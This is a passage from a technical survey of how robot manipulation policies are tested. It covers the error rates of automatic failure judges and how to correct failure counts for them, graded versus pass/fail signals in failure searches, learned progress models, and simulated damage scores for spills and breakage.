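The policies that Zhao and colleagues tested fail on 2 to 4 per cent of attempts in the default layout. At that rate, about four in five of this judge's failure reports would be false. A search that finds harder scenes raises the true failure rate (lower rows of the table). When that rate is about 27 per cent, the judge misses as many failures as it falsely reports, so the count is right, but about a quarter of the reports are still false.

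Precision, the share of reported failures that are real, can be high in a published test but low where failures are rare. *SafeStage* (2026) compares automatic safety evaluators with human labels on 240 rollouts and reports a precision of 95.8 per cent, with 98.8 per cent of violations caught. These figures imply that 162 rollouts were unsafe and 78 were safe, and that the evaluators flagged 7 of the safe ones, a false-alarm rate of 9 per cent. With the same error rates, precision would fall to about 10 per cent if only 1 per cent of rollouts were unsafe. Some of the 7 may have been real violations, because the human reviewers could have missed brief contacts in the video.

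A lenient judge can have this problem too. On VISOR's "pick up" task, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed more than half of the failures but also rejected 16 per cent of the successes. At those rates, it would report 46 real failures and 1,584 false ones in the 10,000 rollouts.

Running each scene several times can spread false alarms across more scenes. With four runs per scene, as in the search by Zhao and colleagues, a scene the policy always handles well has a 31 per cent chance of at least one false alarm if the judge's errors are independent. If the errors come from something in the scene, such as dim light, they affect fewer scenes, but the policy appears to fail consistently in those.

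The simplest remedy is to have a person watch the reported failures. AutoEval's reviewers need one or two minutes for 50 attempts, so at that pace 967 reports would take 20 to 40 minutes. Their review would remove the false alarms but would not find the 24 missed failures.

### Correcting the failure rate

If a tester knows the judge's error rates, simple algebra recovers the true failure rate. The judge reports a failure either because it caught a real one or because it raised a false alarm, so:

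reported rate = catch rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging gives:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example this is (0.0967 − 0.09) ÷ (0.76 − 0.09) = 0.01, which is correct. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation in terms of successes and traces the formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges, estimating the error rates from human-labelled examples.

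When failures are rare, the formula's estimate of the failure rate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. A tester who assumes a false-alarm rate of 8 per cent instead of 9 gets a failure rate of 2.5 per cent, and one who assumes 10 per cent gets −0.5 per cent, which is impossible. With 200 labelled successes, the margin of error on a 9 per cent false-alarm rate is about 4 points either way, which becomes about 6 points either way on the failure rate. Reducing the margin on the false-alarm rate to 1 point would take more than 3,000 labelled successes.

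The correction is also unstable when the judge is weak, because its denominator, (2 × balanced accuracy) − 1, is small. For a judge with a balanced accuracy of 0.77, the denominator is 0.54, so an error of 1 point in the reported rate becomes about 2 points in the corrected one. At 0.60, the best score on assembly, the denominator is 0.20 and the same error becomes 5 points. At 0.50 the denominator is zero and no correction is possible. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance of the estimate grows with the inverse square of the denominator.

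The error rates must also come from the same kind of rollout as the search produces. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to judge robot behaviour, describes a judge whose accuracy differed by eight points between recorded videos and videos generated by a neural network. Error rates can also depend on the policy. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that using one set of error rates to compare two models creates a systematic bias if the judge treats them differently, as AutoEval's cloth-folding judge did with robot policies. A search may also come to produce more rollouts that its oracle misjudges, which makes error rates from ordinary rollouts too low.

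Wan and colleagues describe a useful precaution in Provael, a tool that searches for attacks on robot policies. Next to each attack's success rate, it prints how often its test for unsafe behaviour triggers when there is no attack. For one policy this happened in 2 of 50 rollouts, a sample so small that the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 13 per cent.

Even a failure count perfectly corrected for oracle errors covers only the scenes that the search visited. The search selected scenes that looked difficult, so the count is a poor estimate of how often the robot would fail in an ordinary kitchen.

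### Using a small human-labelled sample

A tester can also correct the count directly, without estimating the two error rates separately. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use this approach to combine many simulated trials with a few real ones. They run the policy in both settings on a random subset of the scenes, measure the average difference, and add it to the simulated result. The same arithmetic works for a judge and a human reviewer, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a success:

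corrected rate = judge's average over all rollouts + average of (human label − judge's label) over the sample

Suppose a person labels 500 of the 10,000 rollouts, chosen at random. On average, the person would find 5 failures in that sample, and the judge would report about 48. Subtracting the difference, 8.7 percentage points, from the reported 9.7 per cent gives 1 per cent. Unlike the previous formula, this correction doesn't require error rates from another dataset, because the sample comes from the rollouts that the tester wants to count.

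Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a Franka arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. For one policy, simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 paired trials and 700 extra simulated ones, the confidence interval was 14 per cent narrower than with the real trials alone. The method needed over 25 per cent fewer real trials to reach that precision than testing without simulation would have. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, it needed over 20 per cent fewer. When the researchers left out one of the object's four starting positions, the correlation fell to about zero and the simulated trials no longer helped.

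The method helps only if the differences between the judge's labels and the human labels vary less than the human labels do. When failures are rare and false alarms are frequent, the differences vary more. In the 1 per cent example, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 0.9 for the 500 human labels alone, so a tester would do better to ignore the judge. With these error rates, the judge starts to help once more than about 12 per cent of rollouts fail.

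When failures are rare, it makes more sense to use the judge to select rollouts for human review. A person could review all 967 reported failures and a random 500 of the passed rollouts. This would confirm about 76 real failures, and the passed rollouts would give a rough estimate of how many the judge missed. A random sample of 1,467 rollouts would contain only about 15 failures.

### How the three oracles compare

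Predicates usually make fewer errors than video judges, but their errors can still change a failure count substantially. When Song and colleagues audited and repaired the checks in RoboTwin 2.0, the failure rate of a policy called LingBot-VA rose from 6.9 to 10.0 per cent, so the original checks had missed almost a third of the failures. On RoboDojo, the checks instead counted some successes as failures, and these made up 13 per cent of the failures reported for the policy VPP. Both figures cover only the defects that the audit found.

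The cause of a defect in a check usually determines whether it misses failures or raises false alarms. Checks that left out a condition, accepted too large a region or declared success too early always produced misses. Checks that imposed a requirement the instruction didn't state always produced false alarms. Only checks that relied on indirect signals, such as the command sent to the gripper, produced both. A tester who reads the code can therefore often predict whether the failure count will be too low or too high.

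Generated checks are harder to assess, because researchers have mostly compared them with hand-written ones, as Valle and colleagues did for MANGO.

A temporal logic monitor correctly computes whether the recorded signals satisfy its formula, but the formula may not describe the failure the owner cares about. SafeManip's contact rule, for instance, ignores quick knocks. Translating ordinary language into a formula can add further errors. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites a test in which GPT-4o translated task descriptions into PDDL, the planning language. A planner could solve 94.4 per cent of the resulting problems, but only 24.8 per cent meant the same as the original description. Automated checks that a formula is well formed and can be satisfied therefore cannot detect that it is the wrong formula.

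| Oracle | Typical errors | Direction | How well measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicates | Poor thresholds, indirect signals, missing or extra conditions | Mostly misses on RoboCasa365, mostly false alarms on RoboDojo, both on RoboTwin 2.0 | Fairly well on those three benchmarks, where Song and colleagues rescored policies' rollouts; rarely elsewhere |
| Temporal logic | Hazards that no rule covers, faulty predicates or thresholds | Few false alarms on human demonstrations; rate of misses unknown | Poorly: the audit by Huang and colleagues covered few passes and no policies |
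| Video judges | Contact that the camera does not show, unclear views, sensitivity to wording | Often misses, but some models and prompts are too strict | Best of the three, across many robots and datasets, though mostly on samples with far more failures than a good policy produces |

The human labels behind these measurements also contain errors. Wan and colleagues point out that studies rarely report how often these labels are wrong, so when an oracle and a label disagree, readers can't tell which is mistaken. This matters most for brief contacts and small gaps, where a simulator can measure an event that a person watching the video cannot see.

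## Whether search needs a graded signal

When failures are rare, nearly every rollout in a search passes, and a pass/fail oracle returns the same result whether the robot missed the wine glass by a millimetre or by half a metre. Supporters of graded scores, such as STL robustness, argue that the optimiser needs this difference to move towards failures. The argument against graded scores is that they can lead the search away from failures, which may make it less effective than picking scenes at random. Current policies also fail so often that random scenes may be enough.

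### How long random sampling takes

If a policy fails in a share p of random scenes, the first failure takes 1/p runs on average. With one failure in 1,000 runs and 200 seconds per run, that is:

1,000 × 200 seconds = 200,000 seconds, or about 56 hours

A tester has a 37 per cent chance of finding no failures in 1,000 runs, and needs about 3,000 runs, which take almost a week, for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Running a hundred simulators in parallel would cut the time for 1,000 runs from 56 hours to about half an hour.

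Many policies fail far more often than this. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared nine policies on real robots in the RoboDojo benchmark, and the best succeeded in only 17 per cent of runs. *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) used an easier task, picking up a single object in simulation, but GR00T-N1.6 still failed in 36 per cent of the scenes from one baseline method.

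| Failure rate | Example | Average runs to first failure | Time at 200 seconds a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | A very reliable policy | 1,000 | 56 hours |
| 4% | The weakest policy of Zhao and colleagues, default layout | 25 | 83 minutes |
| 36% | GR00T-N1.6 picking up an object | 3 | 9 minutes |
| 83% | The best policy on real RoboDojo tasks | 1 | 4 minutes |

Random sampling finds common failures quickly but rare ones slowly, so its speed has to be worked out separately for each kind of failure. A policy that misses a third of its grasps may break a wine glass only once in 1,000 runs, and random sampling would then take 56 hours to find a break. In the simulated clutter tasks where Peng and colleagues found no violations, their true-or-false rules could not show which rollouts had come closest to toppling something.

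### How falsification uses the score

Falsification tools search for the scene with the lowest robustness score and stop when the score becomes negative. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2024) reviews the main ways to choose the next scene.

**Bayesian optimisation** builds a statistical model that predicts the robustness of untried scenes from the scores so far. The model is often a Gaussian process, which gives each prediction an uncertainty. The program runs a scene whose predicted score is low or very uncertain, then updates the model with the result. This method suits slow simulators because it puts a lot of calculation into choosing each run.

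**The cross-entropy method** learns which region to sample from. *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Nair and Althoff, 2020) used it to find traffic situations in which a simulated car broke its safety rules. The program draws a batch of situations from a probability distribution, runs them and sorts them by robustness. It keeps the few with the lowest scores, adjusts the distribution to fit them, and draws the next batch from it.

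For the cup of water, the program might draw 100 positions for the wine glass and keep the ten in which the robot came closest to the glass. If most of those ten are to the left of the shelf, the program will draw more of the next batch from there. If the oracle returns only pass or fail and the robot passes in all 100 scenes, the scenes tie and the program has no basis for choosing ten.

**Evolutionary search** keeps a population of scenes and creates new ones by combining and slightly changing them. It is older than STL robustness and can minimise any score a tester supplies. According to Elimelech and colleagues, it can also handle discrete choices, such as which object stands beside the cup. Many other falsification methods assume that every input is continuous.

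### Where the score stops helping

A score can't guide a search across a plateau, where the score doesn't change. Some rules in a standard car benchmark concern the selected gear, which can only be a whole number. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues report that the robustness score for these rules stays at fixed levels such as 0.5 when the search makes small changes. A rule about which mug a kitchen robot delivers would cause the same problem.

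A tiny difference in a scene can completely change what happens when the robot touches something. *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a gripper 1 millimetre out of place can be enough to make the whole task fail. A Gaussian process usually assumes that similar scenes have similar scores, so it would tend to smooth over such an abrupt change. The gap to the wine glass at least gives some warning before contact, but for a grasp, the tester would have to find a quantity that gets worse before the object slips.

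**Masking.** A search using the unscaled margins from the cup example, where distance hid tilt, would look for scenes where the robot stops short of the shelf and would mostly ignore spills. Elimelech and colleagues note that optimisers can perform much worse on complex or composite rules. The tool ForeSee deals with this by using margins for some parts of a rule and only true-or-false values for the others, and it uses a tree search to decide which parts get which. In household testing, it may be simpler to run a separate search for each requirement. The searches can share data because a program can score one rollout against every rule.

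### Graded search against random sampling

The best numbers come from ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for falsification tools. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used 21 of its rules in September 2026 to test a language model as the optimiser. The model takes the rule, the input names and the results of recent runs, and generates the next input. Each method had ten attempts per rule. The limit was 1,500 simulations for the competition tools and random sampling, and 100 for the language model.

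Random sampling broke 12 of the 21 rules in all ten attempts and never broke six others. For every rule, at least one competition tool succeeded in all ten attempts. The language model did so for 15 rules and ranked first or joint first on 14. These five rules show how much the results vary. The figures are average simulations per successful attempt, with the number of successful attempts in brackets if it was below ten.

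| Rule | Random | Best competition tool | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car stays below a speed limit for 20 seconds | none found | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| Car's speed stays low at first if its engine speed stays low | 74.4 | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| Gear changes (the rule AT54) | 932 (3) | 2.4 | none found |
| Neural-network controller (the rule NN) | 38.6 | 2.0 | 97 (1) |
| Chasing cars (the rule CC5) | 28.5 | 31.4 | 17.1 |

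At 200 seconds a run, a tenfold reduction in simulations on the engine-speed rule would save almost four hours. But random sampling was slightly faster than the best competition tool on the last rule, and far more reliable than the language model on the neural-network controller. Some methods can work despite a plateau in the score. FReaK, the tool that did best on the gear rule, learns a simplified mathematical model of the car from its runs and uses it to calculate a promising input, so it doesn't have to follow changes in the score.

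The language model's success is weak evidence for graded scores, because its very first input broke six of the rules before it had received any score. It could infer from the input names that full throttle and no braking would make a car go fast. In a separate experiment, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues gave a smaller model only numbered inputs and robustness scores. This model broke the speed limit in nine of ten attempts, after about 25 simulations on average, while random sampling never did. But with the same prompt, it also broke another rule on the first try in every attempt, before receiving any score, and random sampling never broke that rule either. Some of a language model's advantage must therefore come from the values it happens to try first.

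A language model could still be useful for household scenes, where names like "wine glass" and "full cup" suggest what might go wrong. The strongest model in the experiments took about 82 seconds to propose each input, which is acceptable if a rollout takes 200 seconds. But none of the 21 rules involves a robot arm. The benchmarks simulate cars, an aircraft, a steam condenser and a neural-network controller, and most of their inputs are smooth signals such as throttle position. The vehicle experiments of Wang and colleagues and the driving study by Elimelech and colleagues don't involve robot arms either.

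A tester can limit the damage from a misleading score by choosing half the scenes at random. If the score is useless, finding the first failure takes at most twice as long on average as with random sampling alone, or 111 hours instead of 56 in the example. If the score is good, the guided half can still produce a failure in a few dozen runs.

### What searches of robot policies have used

Published searches against VLAs have mostly used simpler signals than STL robustness. Zhao and colleagues used the failure share, which turns a pass/fail oracle into a four-level score from 0 to 0.75. This works only if the policy sometimes fails in the first scenes the search tries.

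Kanwal and colleagues ran each scene once and let a statistical model do the grading. At first, their program picks scenes that are as different as possible from the earlier ones. Once it has seen both a success and a failure, it trains a random forest, a standard prediction method, to estimate the probability of failure from the object and its position and orientation. It then scores each candidate scene:

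score = α × predicted probability of failure + (1 − α) × distance from earlier scenes

Both quantities run from 0 to 1. The weight α rises from 0 to 0.85 as the program uses up its budget, so the search explores at first and later concentrates on likely failures. If one scene has a failure probability of 0.8 and a distance of 0.2, and another has a failure probability of 0.3 and a distance of 0.9, the unfamiliar second scene scores higher halfway through the budget, when α is 0.5 (0.60 to 0.50). At the end, the first scene scores higher (0.71 to 0.39).

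With this method, GR00T-N1.6's success rate fell from 64.4 per cent to 34.7 per cent, so the share of scenes that exposed a failure almost doubled. This is good evidence that a manipulation search can learn from pass/fail results alone. But the method can't train its model until it has found a failure. If only one run in 1,000 failed, the first stage would probably take about as long as random sampling to find one, unless spreading the scenes out helped.

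Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Eva-VLA*, used a graded signal that requires no rule about the task. They compared the policy's actions in an altered scene with its actions in the original one, and gave a higher score to scenes that changed the actions more. They recognised that this can mislead, because a robot may take a different route and still complete the task. They therefore added a large bonus for actual failures:

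score = −(sum of the similarity between original and altered actions) + λ × (1 if the task failed, otherwise 0)

The constant λ is large enough that a failure always scores higher than a change of route alone. CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, then searched for the worst object rotations, lighting and positions of distracting images. OpenVLA failed in 23.5 per cent of unaltered LIBERO runs, 56 per cent with random rotations and 83 per cent with optimised ones. Averaged over the four task groups, the failure rate was 38 per cent with random lighting and 63 per cent with optimised lighting. The search helped, but the failure bonus may account for much of the gain, because random rotations caused failures in more than half the runs and so gave the optimiser many failures to learn from.

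*RedVLA* comes closest to using a safety margin. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RedVLA*, add a hazardous or fragile object to a LIBERO scene and try to make the policy hit it, grasp it or otherwise misuse it. They begin with ordinary rollouts, which show where the gripper travels, where it closes and where it shakes, and put the object in one of those regions. Then the search repeats these steps:

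1. Run the policy and test a true-or-false safety predicate. If the robot has broken the rule, stop.
2. For a collision, find the point on the gripper's path that was nearest to the object. For an unwanted grasp, find the nearest place where the gripper closed.
3. Move the object horizontally towards that point, by 1 centimetre in the main experiments. If this would make objects overlap or the scene collapse, halve the step and try again.

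The search uses the distance to the gripper to choose which way to move the object, but only the predicate determines whether a run counts as a failure. A bad direction therefore wastes runs without adding false failures to the list. Each search has a single target, so there are no margins to combine.

Within ten iterations, the search caused the intended violation in 64.9 per cent of trials for OpenVLA and 95.5 per cent for π0.5. These figures overstate the distance signal's contribution, because the initial scenes caused a violation in 39 to 57 per cent of single runs, depending on the policy, before any optimisation. Five runs of the same scene produced at least one violation 49 to 83 per cent of the time, so a search that stops at the first violation presumably gets some of its success from trying again. When the team optimised scenes on one policy and tested them on all six, the violation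 rate in single runs rose by an average of 10 percentage points. Starting the object at a random position gave consistently worse results, so it helped to know from the start where the gripper usually goes.

Zhang and colleagues also placed knives and cups by hand in front of a real Franka arm, which grasped the knives or knocked over the cups in more than 80 per cent of trials. These trials show that the hazards occur on a physical robot, but they did not test the search.

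| Search | What guides it | What it counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Share of four rollouts that failed, and variety in the policy's internal activity | Task not completed |
| Kanwal and colleagues | Predicted probability of failure, and distance from earlier scenes | Task not completed |
| Liu and colleagues (*Eva-VLA*) | Change in the policy's actions, plus a failure bonus | Task not completed |
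| Zhang and colleagues (*RedVLA*) | Position of the gripper's path relative to the object | Safety predicate broken |

Nobody seems to have run the same optimiser on the same manipulation tasks, once with margins and once with pass/fail results, so the evidence that margins speed up a search comes mainly from vehicles and control systems.

### Other ways to grade a run

MANGO checks subgoals in order, which shows how many the robot completed. A search could use that count to rank a run that failed at the first subgoal above one that failed at the last. But the count changes only in whole numbers among failures, and it is the same for every success, so it can't show which success came closer to failing.

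A collision count, or a health score that falls as an object takes damage, can guide a search from light knocks to heavy ones, but neither changes until the robot touches something. A tester could use the robot's distance from the object before contact and the damage measure afterwards.

A video judge that reports a 60 per cent chance of success gives a graded score, at least in form. VISOR's judges would be little help because they were nearly always confident, even when they were wrong. RoboJev's scores vary more and usually rank a success above a failure, but that doesn't show that they can rank two successes.

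**Learned progress.** Some models estimate from video how much of the task a robot has completed at each moment. *PRM-as-a-Judge* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes using these estimates to evaluate policies, because the usual success rate counts a robot that fails at the last step the same as one that never starts.

In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on more than a million videos. It learned to estimate progress from successful demonstrations, and to choose the better of two videos. They tested whether its final scores put failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task in the right order. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Robometer scored 0.64, which means about 82 per cent of pairs were in the right order if there were no ties. The best earlier model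 scored 0.50.

A version trained on progress alone scored only 0.31, although its estimates rose very steadily during successful runs. Tracking progress through a successful run is therefore a poor test of whether a model can recognise a worse attempt. The full model detected failures in 100 videos of a real arm with an average F1 score of 0.81, ranging from 0.94 for moving a banana to 0.58 for folding a towel.

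Lost progress is harder to detect than gained progress. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* tests models on 2,244 video segments that people labelled as showing rising or falling progress. The best F1 score was 0.92 for rising segments and 0.63 for falling ones. The model with the best overall result recognised only half of the falling segments, and general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 recognised at most 29 per cent. In a sample of the falling segments, 78 per cent involved events that a failure search needs to notice, such as dropping an object or failing to place it. Robometer scored 0.50 on falling segments overall, but it was right in 90 per cent of the cases that depended on earlier events in the run.

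Models also struggle to judge small differences in progress. Sudhakar and colleagues showed models two frames from simulated kitchen tasks and asked which was further along. Earlier progress methods were right 73 per cent of the time when the frames were more than seven seconds apart, but 56 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing, when the gap was about one to five seconds. Gemini 3 averaged 55 per cent on the main test.

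Their own critic reached 94 per cent on that test, and 91 per cent with objects absent from its training data. They trained it on pairs of successful and failed runs that began in the same scene, so the data showed how small differences led to different outcomes. Training on successes alone reduced its accuracy on pairs of successful and failed frames by 26 per cent. A search for rare failures may start with no such pairs, though the team suggests that people can quickly record failures by hand.

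None of these tests has a model judge which of two successful runs came closer to failing. Progress scores measure how close the robot came to finishing, so a careful delivery and one that nearly hits the wine glass can both end at 100 per cent. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* does grade successes, using a formula that penalises detours, lost progress and pauses. In simulation, LDA-1B had the best grade for its successes but succeeded in less than 3 per cent of its runs, while the policy with the highest success rate came eighth on that grade. LDA-1B's grade rests on very few successes, but the result gives little reason to think that a smooth success is far from a failure. For a known hazard such as the wine glass, the measured gap is a much more direct guide to how close a run came to failing.

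## Detecting spills, deformation and breakage

Once the robot touches a wine glass, the distance between them no longer indicates how severe the failure is. The oracle then has to detect whether the glass broke, which it can't do in most simulators because they model objects as rigid bodies whose shape never changes. In these simulators, a plate stays intact after any fall, and a cup of water is usually modeled as an empty cup.

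Real contact forces come from atoms and microscopic bumps pressing against each other, which is far too much detail to simulate for a whole robot. Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* that simulators instead reproduce two effects of contact: surfaces don't pass through each other, and sliding surfaces lose energy. These effects determine where a plate goes after a collision but not whether it cracks.

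### What a simulator has to add

| Damage | What the simulator needs | What the oracle reads | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spill | Liquid made of particles | Share of particles outside the container | Grows with the number of particles |
| Deformation | A soft-body model, which divides the object into many small connected pieces | Change of shape after the robot lets go | Grows with the number of pieces |
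| Breakage, estimated | Rigid bodies only | Contact force compared with a threshold | Very low, because the simulator already computes the forces |
| Breakage, simulated | A fracture model, which computes how cracks spread | Whether the object is still in one piece | High, and it needs detailed material data |

Simulating liquid with smaller particles quickly increases the computation needed, because halving their diameter means eight times as many for the same amount of water. Peng and colleagues ran their tasks, some of which involve liquid, in a simulator that supports particles. Their 21,000 rollouts took 1,326 hours on RTX 4090 graphics cards, or just under four minutes each. That time includes rendering and running the policy, so it doesn't show how much the liquid added.

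Soft-body models don't necessarily record damage either. An answer on NVIDIA's developer forum, in *How to add physics and surface deformation (dents, scratches) to USD models*, says that soft objects in the Isaac Sim simulator spring back and that permanent dents and scratches are not built in. One suggested workaround is to replace the object with a damaged version during the simulation, but the program would still need a damage oracle to decide when to do this.

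### Health points in OopsieVerse

Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, estimate damage from quantities that the simulator already has. Their plugin, DamageSim, works in two simulators, OmniGibson (used by BEHAVIOR-1K) and RoboCasa. It gives every tracked object, and the robot, a health score that starts at 100 and can fall to 0. At each step it subtracts any new damage:

health now = health before − (mechanical + thermal + fluid damage)

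An object with several parts has the health of its worst part, so a cabinet with a broken drawer counts as broken.

For mechanical damage, the program splits each contact force on a part into a component along the part's acceleration and a component perpendicular to it. It sums the magnitudes of each component over all contacts to get F∥ and F⊥, respectively. A knock changes an object's motion, so it mostly contributes to F∥. F⊥ is meant to capture squeezing and steady pushing. Because the program sums magnitudes, opposing forces don't cancel. If two fingers squeeze an egg from opposite sides with 6 newtons each, the egg stays still but the program counts 12 newtons.

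The formulas for one step are:

| Damage | Health lost in one step |
|---|---|
| Mechanical | Λ × max(αF∥ + βF⊥ − E, 0) |
| Thermal, too hot | Λ × (T − T_hot), if the temperature T is above T_hot |
| Thermal, too cold | Λ × (T_cold − T), if T is below T_cold |
| Fluid | Λ × max(c − C, 0), where c is the number of liquid particles touching the part |

The weights α and β set how sensitive the object is to each kind of force. E and C are thresholds below which the object takes no damage. Λ sets how fast health falls above them and has a different value for each kind of damage. A laptop, for example, tolerates 20 particles and loses 5 points for each further one, so 40 particles destroy it in a single step. The thermal and fluid formulas work only in OmniGibson, which provides the temperature and liquid readings they need.

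### A squeezed egg and a dropped one

Suppose a gripper holds an invented egg with α = β = 1, a threshold of 10 and a scale of 4. At one step, the force is 12 newtons along the acceleration and 3 across it:

load = 1 × 12 + 1 × 3 = 15

health lost = 4 × (15 − 10) = 20

Five steps like this destroy the egg.

Splitting the force into components and adding them can overstate the load. If both components came from one contact, the actual force would be √(12² + 3²), or about 12.4 newtons, but the formula gives 15. A force of 8 newtons counts as 8 if it points exactly along the acceleration, but as 11.3, which is over the threshold, if it is at 45 degrees to it. When the gripper holds an egg still, the acceleration is almost zero and its direction is mostly numerical noise, so the same grip could count as harmless at one step and damaging at the next.

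A bigger problem is that the published formulas don't include the length of the simulation step. If the gripper squeezes the egg for a thirtieth of a second, the total damage depends on how many steps fit into that time.

Drops behave differently. The contact solvers that Beker and colleagues describe work with the impulse, which is force multiplied by step length. According to *Impact-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (2024), simulators that advance in fixed steps resolve an impact within a single step. The impulse needed to stop a falling egg is fixed, so:

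force = impulse ÷ step length

A 60-gram egg that falls 5 centimetres lands at about 1 metre per second. Stopping it without a bounce takes an impulse of about 0.06 newton-seconds. These are the results for the squeeze and the drop at four simulation speeds:

| Steps per second | Health lost in the squeeze | Force in the drop | Health lost in the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 3.6 N | 0 |
| 120 | 80 | 7.2 N | 0 |
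| 240 | 160 (destroyed) | 14.4 N | 17.6 |
| 480 | 320 (destroyed) | 28.8 N | 75.2 |

Doubling the number of steps per second doubles the damage from the squeeze. The drop is harmless at 120 steps per second but nearly destroys the egg at 480. A tester who changes the step length to speed up a search could therefore change which runs count as failures, even if the robot moves the same way.

Multiplying the damage by the step length would correct the squeeze and the thermal and fluid formulas, but not the drop, because with short enough steps even a light tap produces a force above the threshold. Impacts need a threshold on the impulse instead. A program can apply one in Isaac Sim because each raw contact record contains both the impulse and the step length, according to NVIDIA's *Contact sensor* documentation. Some simulators use softer contacts that spread an impact over several steps, so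 the peak force depends on the chosen contact stiffness.

### What GR00T damaged

Balaji and colleagues tested GR00T, a VLA from NVIDIA, on eight tasks without training it on them. They counted a run as a safe completion if the robot finished the task and DamageSim recorded no damage.

| Task | Completed | Completed without damage | Average health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attach a camera to a tripod | 8% | 4% | 71 |
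| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% | 34 |
| Pick up a scrubber | 28% | 8% | 85 |
| Ignite wood | 60% | 0% | 8 |
| Open a single door | 92% | 32% | 51 |
| Turn on a microwave | 92% | 12% | 41 |
| Move an item from the counter to the microwave | 20% | 20% | 29 |
| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% | 0.2 |

The paper gives 30 runs per task, but every percentage is a multiple of 4, which fits 25 runs. If there were 25, the robot opened the microwave door in 23 runs, one of them without damage.

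In the counter-to-microwave task, every successful run was free of damage, yet average health was only 29, so the damage must have come from the failed runs. A tester who checked only successful runs would have missed it.

In these results, GR00T often exceeded the chosen limits, but whether it would have harmed a real microwave depends on those limits. The threshold is 100 for the microwave and 70 for the robot, and exceeding either by any amount counts as damage. The scale Λ therefore affects average health but not the safe-completion column.

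It would help to know how often a careful human operator also exceeds the limits. Huang and colleagues tested their temporal logic monitor on human demonstrations for this reason. The OopsieVerse demonstrations cover five tasks, but not opening a microwave.

The damage score is also useful for training. Balaji and colleagues trained a policy from scratch to put a plate on a counter. When they rewarded only progress towards the goal, the policy learned to drop the plate, because that was the fastest way to get it down. When they added a penalty for damage, it placed the plate gently and completed the task safely in over 80 per cent of runs, up from almost none. An end-state check would have passed a dropped plate that landed in the right place, because the simulated plate doesn't break.

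### Whether the damage scores match real damage

Balaji and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that people set the parameters by hand, and suggest that language models could supply the values. For a new object, they advise starting with the values for a similar one and adjusting them until the results look right. This is quick, but a threshold chosen this way reflects what the user expects to break.

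| Object | α | β | Threshold E | Scale Λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine glass | 1 | 0.5 | 15 | 100 |
| Beer bottle | 1 | 0.5 | 15 | 100 |
| Wine bottle | 1 | 0.5 | 50 | 100 |
| Plate | 1 | 0.5 | 50 | 10 |
| Coffee cup | 1 | 0.5 | 150 | 1 |

Some of the published values are hard to believe. In the benchmark, a beer bottle is as fragile as a wine glass and starts to take damage at less than a third of the load that damages a wine bottle. The robot starts to lose health at 40 degrees Celsius, slightly above human body temperature. The table of mechanical parameters also has no entry for an egg, although lifting an egg is one of the benchmark's tasks.

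The wine glass takes no damage at a load of 15 but is destroyed in one step at 16, so its health is hardly a graded score. This is fairly realistic, since a glass is either broken or not, but it makes the outcome depend almost entirely on one threshold. The coffee cup loses a point for each unit of load above 150, so it can end a run with a health of 60, though it is unclear what that would mean for a real cup.

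Better parameters would not fix errors in the simulated contact forces. Beker and colleagues point out that several sets of contact forces can sometimes satisfy the same equations, and the solver determines which one the simulator returns. For example, the weight of a rigid four-legged table can be divided among its legs in many ways without the table moving. They also cite a comparison of eight methods for finding contact points, none of which was right in every test. Sharp edges are particularly difficult, which matters for detecting breakage because a cup is likely to chip when its rim hits the edge of a shelf.

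Some evidence suggests that simulators get the motion after an impact right. DAIR Lab's *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-world Impacts* compares simulations with recordings of a tossed cube and of Cassie, a two-legged robot, landing from a jump. The simulators reproduced nearly rigid impacts well but had trouble with elastic ones. However, an object's motion depends on the impulse, while breakage depends heavily on the peak force, so a simulator could predict accurately where a plate bounces and still be wrong about whether it would have cracked.

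Balaji and colleagues also tested two policies on a physical Franka arm. They trained both in simulation, one on demonstrations collected without damage feedback and the other only on demonstrations in which every object's health stayed at 95 or above. Each policy made ten attempts to put a cereal box on a shelf and ten to pour water near a laptop. The policies received object positions instead of camera images. People judged the outcomes by watching for toppled fragile objects, spills on the laptop and other visible harm.

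| Outcome on the real arm | No damage feedback | Damage-filtered training |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 14 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Completed it safely | 1 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Behaved unsafely | 15 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The difference in unsafe behaviour is too large to plausibly be due to chance, although with 20 attempts the true rate for the safer policy could be anywhere from about 3 to 38 per cent. Balaji and colleagues report on the project's website that the safer policy kept further from the laptop while pouring and made room on the shelf by pushing a box of crackers instead of glass bottles.

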